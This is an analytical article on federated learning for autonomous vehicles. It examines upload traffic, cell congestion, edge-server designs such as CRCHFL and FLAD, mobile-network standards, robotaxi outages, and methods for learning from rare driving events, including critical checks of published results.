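| Gain-setting network (131 parameters) | 524 bytes | 52 kilobytes | 52 gigabytes |
| FADNet (317,729) | 1.3 MB | 127 MB | 127 terabytes |
| Inception network (21.8 million) | 87 MB | 8.7 gigabytes | 8.7 petabytes |
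| Adapter with 1% of 7 billion parameters | 280 MB | 28 gigabytes | 28 petabytes |
| Whole model of 7 billion parameters | 28 gigabytes | 2.8 terabytes | 2,800 petabytes |

Seven billion parameters is the size of a small language model, which some researchers now use for driving. Training only an adapter cuts the traffic a hundredfold, but the adapter in the table is still more than three times the size of the whole Inception network. Xiang, Zhi and colleagues (2025) say in *FLAD* that such methods change 0.1% to 1% of the parameters. At 0.1%, the fleet would upload 2.8 petabytes. Storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32 would halve every figure in the table.

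The server can also select fewer cars for each round. If it selects 10,000 of the million cars each time, 100 rounds of training the Inception network require 87 terabytes of uploads, and the average car takes part once. However, each round uses data from only 1% of the fleet, so it is more likely to miss unusual recordings.

### When federating saves traffic

Reducing traffic is one of the usual arguments for federated learning, but it depends on what the cars would otherwise send. Suppose a car takes part in $r$ rounds and each update has size $S$. If the company trained centrally, the car would instead upload recordings of total size $D$. Federating reduces the car's uploads only if

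$$rS < D$$

In *Federated Deep Learning Meets Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) compare one minute of lidar data, about 1,000 MB, with a standard object detection network of 60 MB. A car could upload that network 16 times and still send less data than one minute of lidar. Over 100 training rounds, however, it would send 6 GB, as much as six minutes of lidar. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that federated learning takes many rounds, but argue that a well-pretrained network needs only a few.

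Comparing federated learning with bulk lidar uploads also overstates its savings, because a company that trains centrally need not collect everything. Tesla's cars send selected video clips of several megabytes each. At 5 MB per clip, 100 clips from each of a million cars come to half a petabyte. Federated training of the Inception network for 100 rounds with every car would send about 17 times as much. It would reduce uplink traffic only if each car would otherwise send more than 1,700 clips.

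Federated learning therefore saves much network traffic for small controllers. All 100 FADNet uploads together are smaller than eight seconds of lidar data. It can also save traffic for a larger model if each car joins only a few rounds and the alternative is to upload long recordings. For a large model trained over many rounds, uploading well-chosen clips uses less data, so the reason to use federated learning would have to be privacy or laws against moving the recordings.

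### Many cars in one cell

Congestion becomes a problem when the server starts a round and many cars in the same cell try to upload at once. The fleet's total traffic is a poor measure of congestion, because a network can carry a large total if it has enough time. A car that makes one Inception upload per day averages only about 8,000 bits per second.

If a cell had 500 participating cars and a total uplink capacity of 100 million bits per second (both figures are invented), the cars' Inception updates would occupy the whole uplink for 58 minutes, leaving nothing for other users. Spread over eight hours at night, the same uploads would use about 12% of its capacity. Uploading the full 7-billion-parameter model from all 500 cars would occupy the whole uplink for 13 days.

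Home Wi-Fi would take federated learning traffic off the mobile network for cars parked within range. Compression and staggered reporting times ease the load wherever a car connects, but with staggering, a synchronous round cannot end until the slowest group of cars has reported.

All the cars need the same global model, so the network could send it in one 87 MB downlink broadcast instead of 500 separate transmissions totalling 44 GB. Broadcasting doesn't reduce uplink traffic, because every car's update is different and the cell has to receive each one separately. Wang and colleagues leave the downlink out of their traffic budget, which is reasonable only if the network broadcasts the model.

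### Averaging at the edge first

Another way to organise the traffic is hierarchical federated learning, which places edge servers between the cars and a distant cloud server. Each edge server averages the updates from cars in its area and sends one model to the cloud, which averages the areas. If car $k$ in area $n$ holds $s_{n,k}$ samples and returns the parameters $w_{n,k}$, the two steps are

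$$w_n=\sum_k \frac{s_{n,k}}{s_n}\,w_{n,k},\qquad w=\sum_n \frac{s_n}{s_N}\,w_n$$

where $s_n$ is the number of samples in area $n$ and $s_N$ the number in the whole fleet. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$w=\sum_{n,k}\frac{s_{n,k}}{s_N}\,w_{n,k}$$

which is ordinary FedAvg. With one edge average for every cloud average, the hierarchy changes the route of the data and leaves the resulting model the same.

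Hierarchical aggregation reduces traffic between the edge and the cloud, because an edge server with 500 cars forwards one model instead of 500. The cars still send 500 updates by radio, so it doesn't reduce the load on a crowded cell.

Edge servers can also average their cars' models several times before they contact the cloud. Cars in the same area then learn from one another quickly over short links. But between contacts with the cloud, the models of different areas drift apart, just as individual cars' models do during local training. The models for a mountain area and a city centre may diverge widely.

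### CRCHFL and its 20-gigabyte budget

Kou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Communication Resources Constrained Hierarchical Federated Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, asked how best to use a fixed amount of network traffic. Their method, CRCHFL, breaks a defining rule of federated learning, that raw data stays on the device, by having each car upload some of its raw recordings before federated training begins. The cloud server pretrains a driving model on these recordings and distributes it, and the cars then train it further through the edge servers.

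Every gigabyte spent on recordings is unavailable for model updates. Kou and colleagues choose the split by maximising an estimate of how many useful samples the model learns from:

$$\alpha x+\gamma\left(1-\frac{d}{I_e I_c T}\right)y$$

Here $x$ is the number of raw samples the cars upload and $y$ the number they use in federated training. $T$ is the number of cloud rounds, $I_c$ the number of edge averages per cloud round, and $I_e$ the number of local training passes between edge averages. The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, discounts the uploaded samples because training in the cloud may not match conditions on the road. The factor $\gamma$ discounts federated samples because training on scattered data usually performs worse than central training. If training stops early, the bracket reduces their value further by an amount that depends on the constant $d$. The quality of the resulting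 plan depends on how accurate the estimates of $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $d$ are.

The group tested CRCHFL with five simulated cars in CARLA, two in one town and three in another, with an edge server in each town. The cars had about 13,000 training samples between them. Each sample paired images from four cameras with the steering, throttle and brake that CARLA's autopilot applied. One branch of the network set the throttle and brake. The other chose one of seven steering levels, and the main measure was how often it chose the right one.

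With a budget of 20 gigabytes, CRCHFL's steering accuracy was 10.33% higher than that of plain hierarchical training and 12.41% higher than that of training without edge servers. The hierarchical methods each completed nine cloud rounds, and the method without edge servers completed 13.

The hierarchy completes fewer rounds within the budget because each round needs more transfers. In a direct round, five cars each upload and download a model, for a total of ten transfers. A hierarchical round adds four transfers between the edge servers and the cloud. These counts are consistent with a model of about 150 MB, in which case nine hierarchical rounds would use about 19 GB. The raw recordings would then have taken only about 1 GB, so a small amount of shared data may have helped a lot. The budget also counts a wired transfer between servers the same as a radio transfer from a car, although radio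 capacity is much scarcer. A budget that covered only the radio links would have favoured the hierarchy more.

Kou and colleagues also fixed the number of local passes between edge averages at two, three or four. Four gave the best accuracy, because less frequent edge averaging left more of the budget for cloud rounds.

In the driving demonstrations, the car using the CRCHFL model got through T-junctions and corrected its course when it strayed. The car using the hierarchical baseline hit a roadside pole in one scene and collided at a junction in another, and the car using the direct baseline collided or crossed the road's edge. These are a few chosen scenes, so they illustrate the accuracy figures but add little evidence.

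Because neither baseline began with a pretrained model, the comparison does not separate the value of the raw recordings from that of the traffic plan. A company might get most of the same benefit by pretraining on recordings from its own test cars, without asking customers for raw data, but the experiment did not include this option.

Kou and colleagues list the small number of cars and towns and the absence of fading among their study's limitations. The lack of fading matters in a study of scarce communication because every simulated transfer succeeds, so 20 gigabytes always covers the planned number of rounds. On a real channel, failed uploads would use up some of those 20 gigabytes without delivering anything.

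### Links for training and links for driving

In all the training methods covered so far, a lost connection delays learning, but the car continues to drive with the model it already has. Wang and colleagues explicitly separate training from driving. Training changes a copy of the network, and the version that drives stays fixed until the supplier and the customer have accepted a new one. A car could miss a month of training rounds and still drive exactly as it did before, with an older model.

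*iFLOW* shows that a training system can depend very little on any one connection. Wang, Yao and colleagues trained three neural networks at once on three small NVIDIA Jetson computers, which stood in for cars and communicated over Wi-Fi. One network predicted drivers' manoeuvres, one detected objects and one detected lanes. The computers could join or leave at any time, and none had to wait for the others. A language model on the server decided which network each computer should train next. If its answer was unusable, the server chose at random. A bad decision or a lost connection in such a system wastes some training time.

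A run-time link is a connection the car uses while driving, for example to receive a path from a server. If the link fails, the car may lose a driving decision it needs within a fraction of a second. Federated learning does not require such a link, since the global model can run on the car's computer, as the speed controller and the steering networks do. A designer adds one when the model is too large to run there.

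### FLAD: waypoints from an edge server

FLAD, a system by Xiang and colleagues, splits the driving model between the car and an edge server. The car runs a vision encoder, a neural network that condenses camera and lidar data into a compact set of features, and sends the features to the server. A language model on the server combines them with navigation instructions and returns waypoints, which a PID controller in the car turns into steering, throttle and braking. Federated training applies to the vision encoder. The language model is trained mainly in the cloud and on the edge server, which adapts it to the local area.

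The argument for placing the language model at the edge is that vehicles may have too little memory for it. Xiang and colleagues estimate that driving models have grown from about 2 gigabytes to more than 16, while a vehicle may have less than 12 available. Training takes about ten times as much memory as the model itself.

FLAD therefore lets several cars train one copy of the encoder. It divides the network into consecutive pieces and gives each car as many as its memory can hold. The first car processes a sample and passes the intermediate result to the next car, and this continues to the end of the network. Corrections then pass back through the cars in reverse order. The cars take turns going first so that each contributes its own recordings.

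This arrangement needs far more communication than FedAvg because the cars exchange data at every training step. In one test, Xiang and colleagues split the encoder between two Jetson boards, which exchanged about 2.4 gigabytes in 871 seconds, at 22 million bits per second. A random split of the network was slower, taking 1,301 seconds at 15 million bits per second. Even with the better split, the boards exchanged as much data as 28 uploads of the Inception network. The link also has to sustain 22 million bits per second for almost 15 minutes, and most of the US uplink measurements in the previous section were below 10 million. The group names this wireless overhead as a problem for future work.

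If a car leaves the chain, training stops until the others have taken over its piece. FLAD works out replacement plans in advance and regularly stores backups on the edge server. After a car leaves, the server sends the remaining cars only the pieces that have changed. Training resumed after 5 seconds, compared with 30 for a standard recovery tool and 50 for a complete restart. These times are for the training chain and do not measure how quickly a moving car gets its waypoints back.

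FLAD's driving results in CARLA are weak. Training with FLAD raised the encoder's accuracy on traffic lights from 79.9% to 92.66%, and the trained encoders increased route completion by 15% and the driving score by 16%. But with its best language model, the system completed 30.8% of its routes on average, with an infraction score of 0.38 and a driving score of 30.

The last figure should be the product of the other two, but 30.8 times 0.38 is about 12. An average of products can differ from the product of the averages, but to reach 30, the car would have had to cover almost all of its distance on routes with hardly any violations and collect nearly all its penalties on routes where it barely moved. Whichever figure is right, the car covered less than a third of the average route. The group also reports no driving test in which the link was slow or failed.

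### The cost of an outage at 30 metres per second

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second, 150 metres in the 5 seconds FLAD takes to restart training, and 1.5 km in 50 seconds.

When a car that receives waypoints from a server loses its connection, its PID controller can continue to follow the last set, which might cover the next two seconds, or 60 metres. These waypoints do not account for anything that happens after the server computed them. If a car ahead brakes, the server cannot send a revised plan.

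Stopping takes longer than the stored path lasts. With firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car at this speed needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{30^2}{2\times 6}=75\text{ metres}$$

and 5 seconds to stop. Even if it brakes as soon as the link fails, the waypoints run out 15 metres before it comes to rest. On a bend, it would spend those metres without a path to follow. Longer waypoint sequences would cover the gap, but the later points would rest on older information. The car therefore needs a fallback controller and enough perception on board to find its lane and avoid obstacles by itself.

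Slow links cause a milder form of the same problem. For each decision, the car has to wait for the features to reach the server, the language model to compute waypoints and the waypoints to return. If this takes half a second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 15 metres before the waypoints arrive. Each of the repeated handovers that Fezeu and colleagues measured would add to the delay.

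### What mobile standards require

3GPP, the partnership of standards organisations that writes the specifications for mobile networks, treats vehicle control and model training as very different services. The vehicle figures below come from ETSI's *Service requirements for enhanced V2X scenarios* (2026), the European edition of 3GPP's standard for vehicle communication. The model training figures come from 3GPP's *Performance requirements*.

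| Use | Maximum delay | Reliability | Data rate per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency alignment of cars' paths | 3 ms | 99.999% | 30 million bits |
| Remote driving | 5 ms | 99.999% | 25 million up, 1 million down |
| Cooperative collision avoidance | 10 ms | 99.99% | 10 million bits |
| Download of a 2.4 MB automotive model | 1 s | 99.999% (availability) | 22 million bits |
| Federated learning, 10 MB compressed update | 1 s | not yet set | 81 million bits each way |
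| Federated learning, 132 MB uncompressed update | 1 s | none given | 1 billion bits each way |

FLAD's use of the network most resembles remote driving, which ETSI defines to include driving by a computer in the cloud. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 centimetres during a 5-millisecond delay. An older 4G standard, 3GPP's *Requirements*, allowed one second for a message to reach a server, in which time the same vehicle would travel 30 metres.

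ETSI defines reliability as the probability that a message of a given size crosses the radio link within the permitted time. At 99.999% reliability, a car that exchanges 20 messages a second, or 72,000 an hour, would miss fewer than one an hour on average. One miss is usually harmless, because the next message follows after 50 milliseconds. But losses come in runs. In 5 seconds without coverage, a car misses 100 messages in a row, as many as the 99.999% requirement would allow in about 139 hours. An engineer cannot tell from an average reliability figure how often such a run will happen.

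These are also system requirements, and a driver can't assume that every road has that level of service. The best average uplink in the Minneapolis tests was 77.7 million bits per second. That is more than three times the 25 million that one remotely driven car needs, but less than a tenth of the rate for an uncompressed federated update and slightly below the rate for a compressed one. This shortfall hardly matters for training, because the one-second limit comes from image recognition and a driving fleet can wait longer.

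The number of cars is the greater difficulty when driving depends on the network. ETSI's example of a congested site is a junction of three ten-lane motorways, with up to 4,300 cars per square kilometre. 3GPP's target for urban uplink capacity is 50 gigabits per second per square kilometre, enough to drive 2,000 cars remotely at 25 megabits per second each. At the junction's peak density, more than half of the cars would have no remote driving service, even if nobody there used a phone. Compact features like FLAD's should need less capacity than the video used for remote driving, though Xiang and colleagues don't report how much data FLAD sends while driving.

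### How priority protects safety messages

Training traffic and safety messages may share a cell, so the network must prioritise one when it cannot carry both. A 5G network assigns each data flow to a service class with a default priority, a delay budget and a permitted error rate. In 3GPP's standardised classes, where a lower number means a higher priority, collision avoidance has priority 18 and remote driving has 21. AI model downloads have 60 or 70, and much ordinary internet traffic has 80 or 90.

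Suppose 500 cars are uploading model updates in the ordinary data class when one of them sends a collision warning. The base station gives the warning the next available radio resources and holds back part of the uploads. The uploads take a few milliseconds longer, and any that miss the deadline can wait for a later round.

This protection depends on the operator choosing the right class. Lower numbers mean higher priority, and one class for vehicle messages has a default of 65, behind model downloads at 60. Federated uploads have no standard class of their own, and an operator that gave them high priority to speed up training could delay some messages between vehicles. Treating the uploads as ordinary data, at 80 or 90, is safer because training can tolerate the delay.

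Priority also cannot help if all the urgent traffic is of the same kind. If 100 cars need remote driving in a cell that can support four, putting remote driving first still leaves 96 without it. Priority cannot restore a signal lost in a tunnel or through a power failure at a mast.

ETSI requires the network to be able to warn a vehicle application that its connection may soon become worse than the application needs. A car that depends on an edge server could then slow down or leave the motorway before it reached a gap in coverage. The forecasting method and its required accuracy are outside the standard's scope. 3GPP's *AI/ML model transfer in 5GS* provides for similar warnings to AI applications, including warnings about congestion and devices moving to another area. A training server could use these to postpone a round. A false alarm would make the server miss a chance to train, but a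 missed warning could leave a car that depends on the network travelling at full speed with no path to follow.

### Robotaxis that waited for help

Driverless taxis do most of their driving with onboard software, but they still depend on help over a network. In August 2023, about ten Cruise taxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said that heavy mobile use at a music festival had delayed its connection to the cars.

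In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's taxis stopped at some junctions. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed and some had to wait. The bottleneck was remote assistance, so a faster radio link would not have removed it.

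Both incidents came from run-time dependence, and neither involved federated training. In each, a single event affected many cars at the same time. Failures of cars in the same city are not independent, so a company that plans its network or remote staff for the average number of requests will have too little capacity on such a day. Training traffic is the easiest load to remove, since the server can cancel the round.

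## Learning from rare and dangerous situations

The main safety argument for training across a fleet is that one car's experience of a rare event can protect the others. According to Zeng and colleagues, a jointly trained controller can adapt to situations its own car has never encountered if other cars have. This depends on how much of what is learned from rare events remains after the cars' model updates are averaged.

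### One part in 100,000

Suppose 1,000 cars hold equal amounts of data, and one of them has recorded an emergency stop behind a crash. Samples from that stop make up 1% of the car's data. FedAvg gives the car a weight of one in 1,000, so the event supplies

$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

of the fleet's training. A larger fleet doesn't change this share. If one car in 1,000 has such a recording, a million cars hold 1,000 of them, which gives the model more varied examples, but together they still supply one part in 100,000.

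A car that takes 20 training steps and draws one random sample for each, as in DFP, misses the event in about 82% of rounds, so the event has no influence in those rounds. When the car does draw a relevant sample, averaging shrinks any resulting parameter change to a thousandth of its size, and the other cars' training may reverse it in the next round.

The pooled recordings used in central training would also contain only one relevant sample in 100,000. But an engineer who has the recordings can search for the event, copy it a thousand times and test the model on it. A federated server receives only parameters, so it depends on the cars for all of these steps.

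The event's share of samples also understates its influence in one respect. A model that handles ordinary driving well makes small errors on ordinary samples and large errors on unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar samples change its parameters more. If each rare sample has 100 times the effect of an ordinary one, the event accounts for about a thousandth of the total effect. The model could then learn from the event over many rounds, provided that the car keeps taking part and doesn't overwrite the recording with more recent trips.

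A car may also leave the fleet for good, and *MPT* (2026) describes how a class of object becomes rare when the departing car held most of its samples. The paper proposes keeping a prototype, which summarizes the features the network computes for that class, and updating it as the network changes.

### Rare classes and overall accuracy

In *FedRAW*, Bajpai, Saxena and colleagues (2026) measured how much a federated model can lose without any visible change in its average performance. They trained a network across 30 clients to recognise 47 kinds of handwritten character, using a server that combined updates as they arrived. Only two clients had examples of each of the three rare characters, while 20 had examples of each common one.

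Accuracy on the rare characters was 16.9% when all the clients were equally fast, and 2.3% when the clients with rare characters were slower. The second case resembles a fleet in which the cars on unusual roads have the worst coverage. Overall accuracy stayed at 75% to 77% in every version of the experiment, so an engineer who checked only that figure would have missed the failure.

*FedLTLib* (Lin and Wang, 2026), a benchmark of 13 methods, shows the same pattern on image datasets in which a few classes supply most of the samples. On a dataset with 200 classes, FedAvg and FedProx often had close to zero accuracy on the rarest classes but moderate accuracy on common ones. FedProx, the source of DFP's penalty, also had lower overall accuracy than FedAvg in all six tests on two smaller datasets. One plausible reason is that a penalty for moving away from the global model also limits how much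 a client with unusual data can contribute.

Neither study involved driving, but *FedE2E* offers some evidence from a driving simulator. Its merged model did better than every client's own model in four of five driving skills, including emergency braking. In the fifth, giving way, the model trained only on Town03 did better. The experiment had only three clients, each with far more data than a single rare event would provide.

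### Reweighting, grouping and personal models

The simplest remedy is for the car to give relevant samples more weight in training. If the car in the example gives each sample from the emergency stop 100 times the normal weight, the stop makes up about half of the car's training and about one part in 2,000 of the fleet's. The car needs a rule for finding such samples, such as selecting any braking harder than 5 metres per second squared. A bad rule would also give extra weight to samples caused by potholes and sensor faults.

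The server can instead give more weight to clients with unusual data. In FedRAW, each client reports once what fraction of its data belongs to each class, and the server computes a rarity score

$$S_i=\sum_l \frac{\text{fraction of client } i\text{'s data in class } l}{\text{number of clients that hold class } l}$$

It then weights each client in proportion to its score. In the 1,000-car example, suppose every car has examples of the ordinary classes and only one has an example of the emergency stop. That car's score is $0.01/1+0.99/1000$, or about 0.011, and every other car's is 0.001. Its weight rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the event's share of the training rises to about one part in 9,200. The influence of everything else the car sends rises by the same factor, including its ordinary driving and any errors.

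Bajpai and colleagues compared the method with FedFa, in which the server weights updates equally; CA2FL, in which the server reuses each client's last update when it has no new one; and ordinary FedAvg, in which the server waits for every client. The table gives accuracy on rare classes when the clients that hold them are slow.

| Images | FedFa | FedRAW | CA2FL | FedAvg, waiting for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
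| Handwritten characters | 6.0% | 30.2% | 25.7% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.0% | 33.8% | 44.9% | 53.2% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 12.8% | 43.2% | 45.3% | 64.8% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | 29.6% | 47.6% | 42.0% | 64.9% |

FedRAW improved rare-class accuracy on all four datasets and changed overall accuracy by less than three percentage points compared with FedFa. But waiting for every client worked best on each dataset. Since a driving fleet has no urgent need to finish a round, a longer deadline may protect rare data better than a complex weighting rule, though neither helps with a car that never connects.

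An alternative that needs no information about classes is to give more weight to clients with a high loss. q-FedAvg, an existing method of this kind, reached only 0.1% accuracy on the rare characters at its strong setting and cut overall accuracy to 50.3%. A client can have a high loss for many reasons other than holding rare data.

Rarity weighting also has drawbacks. Relying more on a few clients makes each update noisier, and the class fractions that clients report reveal something about where and how a car has driven. A speed controller's recordings have no classes, so someone has to decide what counts as rare. *SAIL* (2026), a study of trajectory prediction, notes that researchers have no consistent definition of a "long-tail" trajectory. *Active Client Selection in Federated Trajectory Prediction with Uncertainty-Awareness and Heterogeneous Complexity* (2026) avoids classes by choosing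 cars according to how uncertain and complex their surroundings are. However, a busy junction can be highly uncertain without being rare.

Another approach is to group similar clients and train one model per group. If the server puts the car from the example in a group of ten, the event supplies one part in 1,000 of that group's training but doesn't affect the models used by the other 990 cars. Grouping suits conditions that recur for some cars, such as snow or mountain roads, but not events that could happen to any car. It also requires enough information to tell which cars are similar.

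With personal models, each car adapts the global model, or part of it, to its own data. *PALCAS* (Ibork, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites one that predicts lane changes for different clusters of driver behaviour. A personal model can fit a car's usual routes better, but most cars' own data contain no emergencies. Training on those data can erase what the global model learned about emergencies from other cars.

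Correcting for rare classes can also harm the clients it seems designed to help. Lin and Wang found that two methods, FedGraB and FedLoGe, often raised overall accuracy by pushing every client's training towards globally rare classes. Clients whose own data came mainly from those classes sometimes did worse. In a fleet, the equivalent would be a correction for snow that made the model worse for cars in snowy regions.

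### Data quality and the missing minus sign

Zeng's group instead use data quality to set the rewards in the contracts described earlier. They score the quality of car $n$ as

$$\beta_n=s_n^2\left[\frac{\eta(1+\gamma)I}{2s_N}\,\|\nabla f_n(w_t)\|^2-C\sigma^2\right]$$

where the symbols have the same meaning as in Theorem 1, their convergence bound for DFP. The first term is the car's expected contribution to progress and the second is its noise. Quality also grows with the square of the number of samples $s_n$, so a car with twice as much data and the same gradient scores four times as high.

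The paper probably prints this formula with a sign error. Part of the noise factor $C$ comes from DFP's penalty, and the printed formula adds that part to the score instead of subtracting it. In Theorem 1 the same part raises the bound on the loss, so it must lower the car's quality, and a later equation in the paper subtracts it.

The sign decides who takes part. With the published step size, penalty and number of local steps, the penalty's noise term is nearly twice as large as the progress term when the squared gradient equals $\sigma^2$. The remaining noise terms are negligible if the gradient changes slowly. With the plus sign, every car would then have positive quality and the contract would exclude nobody. With the minus sign, a car has positive quality only if

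$$\|\nabla f_n(w_t)\|^2>1.95\,\sigma^2$$

This condition is a serious problem for rare events. Suppose the model already handles ordinary driving, so that only samples from the event produce a gradient, and each produces the same gradient of size $G$. If the event makes up a fraction $q$ of the car's data, the car's average gradient is $qG$. The variance between its samples is $q(1-q)G^2$, and $\sigma^2$ must be at least that large. Positive quality therefore requires

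$$q^2G^2>1.95\,q(1-q)G^2$$

which holds only if $q$ is above 0.66. About two thirds of the car's data would have to come from the event. A car that has mostly recorded unfamiliar driving can score highly, but the car in the example, with 1%, has negative quality. The contract would pay it nothing, and it would not transmit. The calculation is idealised, but it shows that the score treats a brief, important event in a long ordinary recording as noise.

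### A contract for two types of car

The server has no access to the cars' data, so it can't measure the data's quality. Zeng and colleagues use contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to design offers when the other side has private information. They divide $\beta_n$ by the fleet's total number of samples to get a quality $\theta$, then sort the cars with positive quality into types. Their simulation uses seven. The server has information only on how common each type is. For each type, it offers a contract that pairs a transmit power $P$ with a reward $R$.

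A car of type $m$ that accepts a contract gains

$$U=\theta_m R-u\,(E+P\,t)$$

where $E$ is the energy it uses for training, $t$ is the transmission time and $u$ is the price of energy. The contracts must meet two main conditions. Each type must gain at least zero from the contract meant for it, or it would refuse, and no type may gain more from another type's contract. The rewards must also fit the server's budget, and no power may exceed the car's maximum.

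For given rewards, the server asks for the highest powers that satisfy these conditions:

$$P_1=\frac{\theta_1R_1-uE}{ut},\qquad P_m=P_{m-1}+\frac{\theta_m(R_m-R_{m-1})}{ut}$$

Take two types with qualities 1 and 2, rewards of 1 and 2, a computing cost $uE$ of 0.2, and $u$ and $t$ both equal to 1. The powers are

$$P_1=1\times1-0.2=0.8,\qquad P_2=0.8+2\times(2-1)=2.8$$

in arbitrary units. The table shows what each car gains from each contract.

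| | Contract 1 (power 0.8, reward 1) | Contract 2 (power 2.8, reward 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 car | 1 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 0 | 2 − 0.2 − 2.8 = −1 |
| Type 2 car | 2 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 1 | 4 − 0.2 − 2.8 = 1 |

The type 1 car chooses contract 1, which leaves it no better or worse off. The type 2 car gains equally from both contracts and, under the theory's assumption, picks the one meant for it. Lowering the second power to 2.7 would break the tie, because the type 2 car would gain 1.1 from contract 2, while a type 1 car would still lose 0.9.

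The cars sort themselves this way because the formula multiplies the reward by the car's data quality, so a type 2 car values each unit of reward twice as much as a type 1 car does. It's hard to see why an owner with better data would value money more. If both owners valued it equally, each would gain 0 from contract 1 and lose 1 on contract 2. Both would choose contract 1, and the server couldn't use their choices to tell whose data was better.

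The conditions ensure that an honest calculation leads to the right contract, but cars could still cheat because the server can check only the transmission. A car could skip training, return the global model unchanged and save the computing cost of 0.2. A car with a faulty sensor could also overestimate its quality and accept the higher reward. To prevent this, the server would have to pay for measured improvement on test data it trusts, which is difficult if those data lack the event that the improvement concerns.

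### Convergence speed as a measure of safety

With the contract, training reached a loss of 0.05 in about 30 rounds instead of about 50. At the published 0.02 seconds per round, that saves about 0.4 seconds, which has little value for safety.

Loss is also an average, so a low value can hide dangerous errors. Suppose the loss is the squared speed error in metres per second, and the controller is 10 metres per second off target in every sample of an event that supplies one part in 100,000 of the data. The event then adds

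$$\frac{10^2}{100{,}000}=0.001$$

to the loss, or 2% of the 0.05 target. The controller could meet the target and still fail every time the event happened.

Faster convergence may even indicate a problem, because the contract speeds up training by excluding cars with negative scores, and the calculation above suggests that these could include cars with brief recordings of emergencies. It would be more useful to train controllers with and without the contract, test them only on harsh braking, and compare the number of collisions or the smallest gap to the car in front.

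### Learning by trial in simulated traffic

Waiting for real emergencies is slow and dangerous, so some researchers simulate them and train cars in the simulator by reinforcement learning. The simulated car receives a numerical reward after each action, such as a small bonus for keeping up speed or a large penalty for a collision. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, to increase its total reward. In federated reinforcement learning, several clients do this in different traffic and regularly average their policies or other networks they use for learning.

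*Federated Learning Based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Extreme Scenarios* (Zhang, Hou and Ho, 2025) trained cars in Hong Kong to cross a simulated junction where the traffic lights had failed. Other vehicles drove aggressively straight across, one every ten time steps. Three clients learned to turn left, go straight and turn right, controlling only their acceleration. An edge server averaged their networks.

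The federated cars reached an average reward of 6.0 after 4,593 time steps. Separately trained cars took 6,068, and a single model that practised all three tasks took 9,841. These counts appear to be per car. If so, the three federated cars used 13,779 steps in total, more than the single model, and comparing the two mainly shows the benefit of practising in parallel. The comparison with separate training is fairer because both versions used three cars.

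The federated model had the lowest collision rate on all three tasks, each tested over 100 episodes. But 100 episodes are too few to establish a low risk, because even with no collisions the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The choice of reward also mattered. In an earlier test without federation, cutting the collision penalty to a tenth produced a collision rate of 9%. A much smaller penalty for delay produced no collisions, but the car took 74.83 steps on average to cross, which Zhang and colleagues considered slow enough to obstruct others.

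### Optimising the worst outcomes

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average result, which can favour a risky action. Suppose staying in lane always earns 10 points, while overtaking earns 11 points 99% of the time and loses 50 points 1% of the time. Overtaking has the higher average, 10.39. A cautious designer might instead use the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is 10 for staying in lane and 4.9 for overtaking.

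*Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (Millard, Alm and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea across clients. Each client has a policy and a critic, a second network that here predicts the whole range of outcomes an action could have. The policy learns from a combination of the average outcome and the worst ones. Clients share only their critics and keep their policies local, so the design is partly personalized.

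Averaging the critics can hide rare dangers. If one client's critic predicts a small chance of a crash and the others predict none, the averaged critic may predict a slightly worse result but no crash. To limit this, each client builds a reference from its own recent critics, giving more weight to those that predicted worse outcomes, and keeps the new critic close to that reference.

The group tested the method on a simulated highway with five clients whose traffic differed in density and speed. The accident rate is the fraction of episodes with at least one collision, averaged over 30 runs.

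| Method | Accident rate |
|---|---|
| Each client alone | 0.811 |
| FedAvg | 0.736 |
| FedAvg with worst outcomes | 0.678 |
| FedAvg with worst outcomes and the reference | 0.653 |

Sharing the critics and emphasising bad outcomes both helped. The evidence that the reference helped is weaker, because the last improvement, 0.025, is only about one and a half times its standard error. The best method still had an accident in about two of every three episodes, so the highway test provides little evidence about rare events.

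A second test represented rare events more realistically. Six clients moved objects around a grid containing a hazard that only occasionally caused harm. The full method had a catastrophe rate of 1.7%, compared with 2.4% for FedAvg. It also earned 21% less reward, since avoiding a dangerous shortcut means giving up reward when the shortcut usually works.

### Lane changes directed from the roadside

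PALCAS directs connected cars along a simulated 2.4 km highway with five lanes and several ramps. Its clients are three roadside units, each of which sends lane-change, acceleration and braking commands to the cars in its 0.8 km segment. The units average their networks with the usual weighting by data size. The reward favours safe gaps, steady speeds and moving towards the exit lane as a car's exit approaches.

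Ibork and colleagues compared PALCAS with a single central controller and with three units that learned separately. The table shows the percentage of connected cars involved in a collision.

| Connected cars in traffic | PALCAS | Central controller | Separate units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.63% | 4.80% | 8.00% |
| 10% | 5.70% | 3.22% | 8.31% |
| 20% | 4.99% | 4.73% | 7.51% |
| 40% | 3.70% | 3.04% | 8.12% |
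| 60% | 2.45% | 3.05% | 10.00% |

PALCAS was safer than separate units at every level. The central controller was safer than PALCAS at every level except the last, but the differences between them were mostly small compared with the variation between runs. Federated training may account for only part of PALCAS's advantage over the separate units, because those units also lacked the coordination that PALCAS units have while directing traffic.

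Removing the part of the reward that prepares cars for their exits had a much larger effect. PALCAS's collision rate at 60% rose from 2.45% to 26.32%, well above that of the separate units, even though its cars still shared experience.

PALCAS also depends on a wireless connection during driving, because the roadside unit makes the driving decisions. The unit computed 90% of them within a tenth of a second, the length of one simulation step. The other 10% would arrive late even if the connection added no delay.

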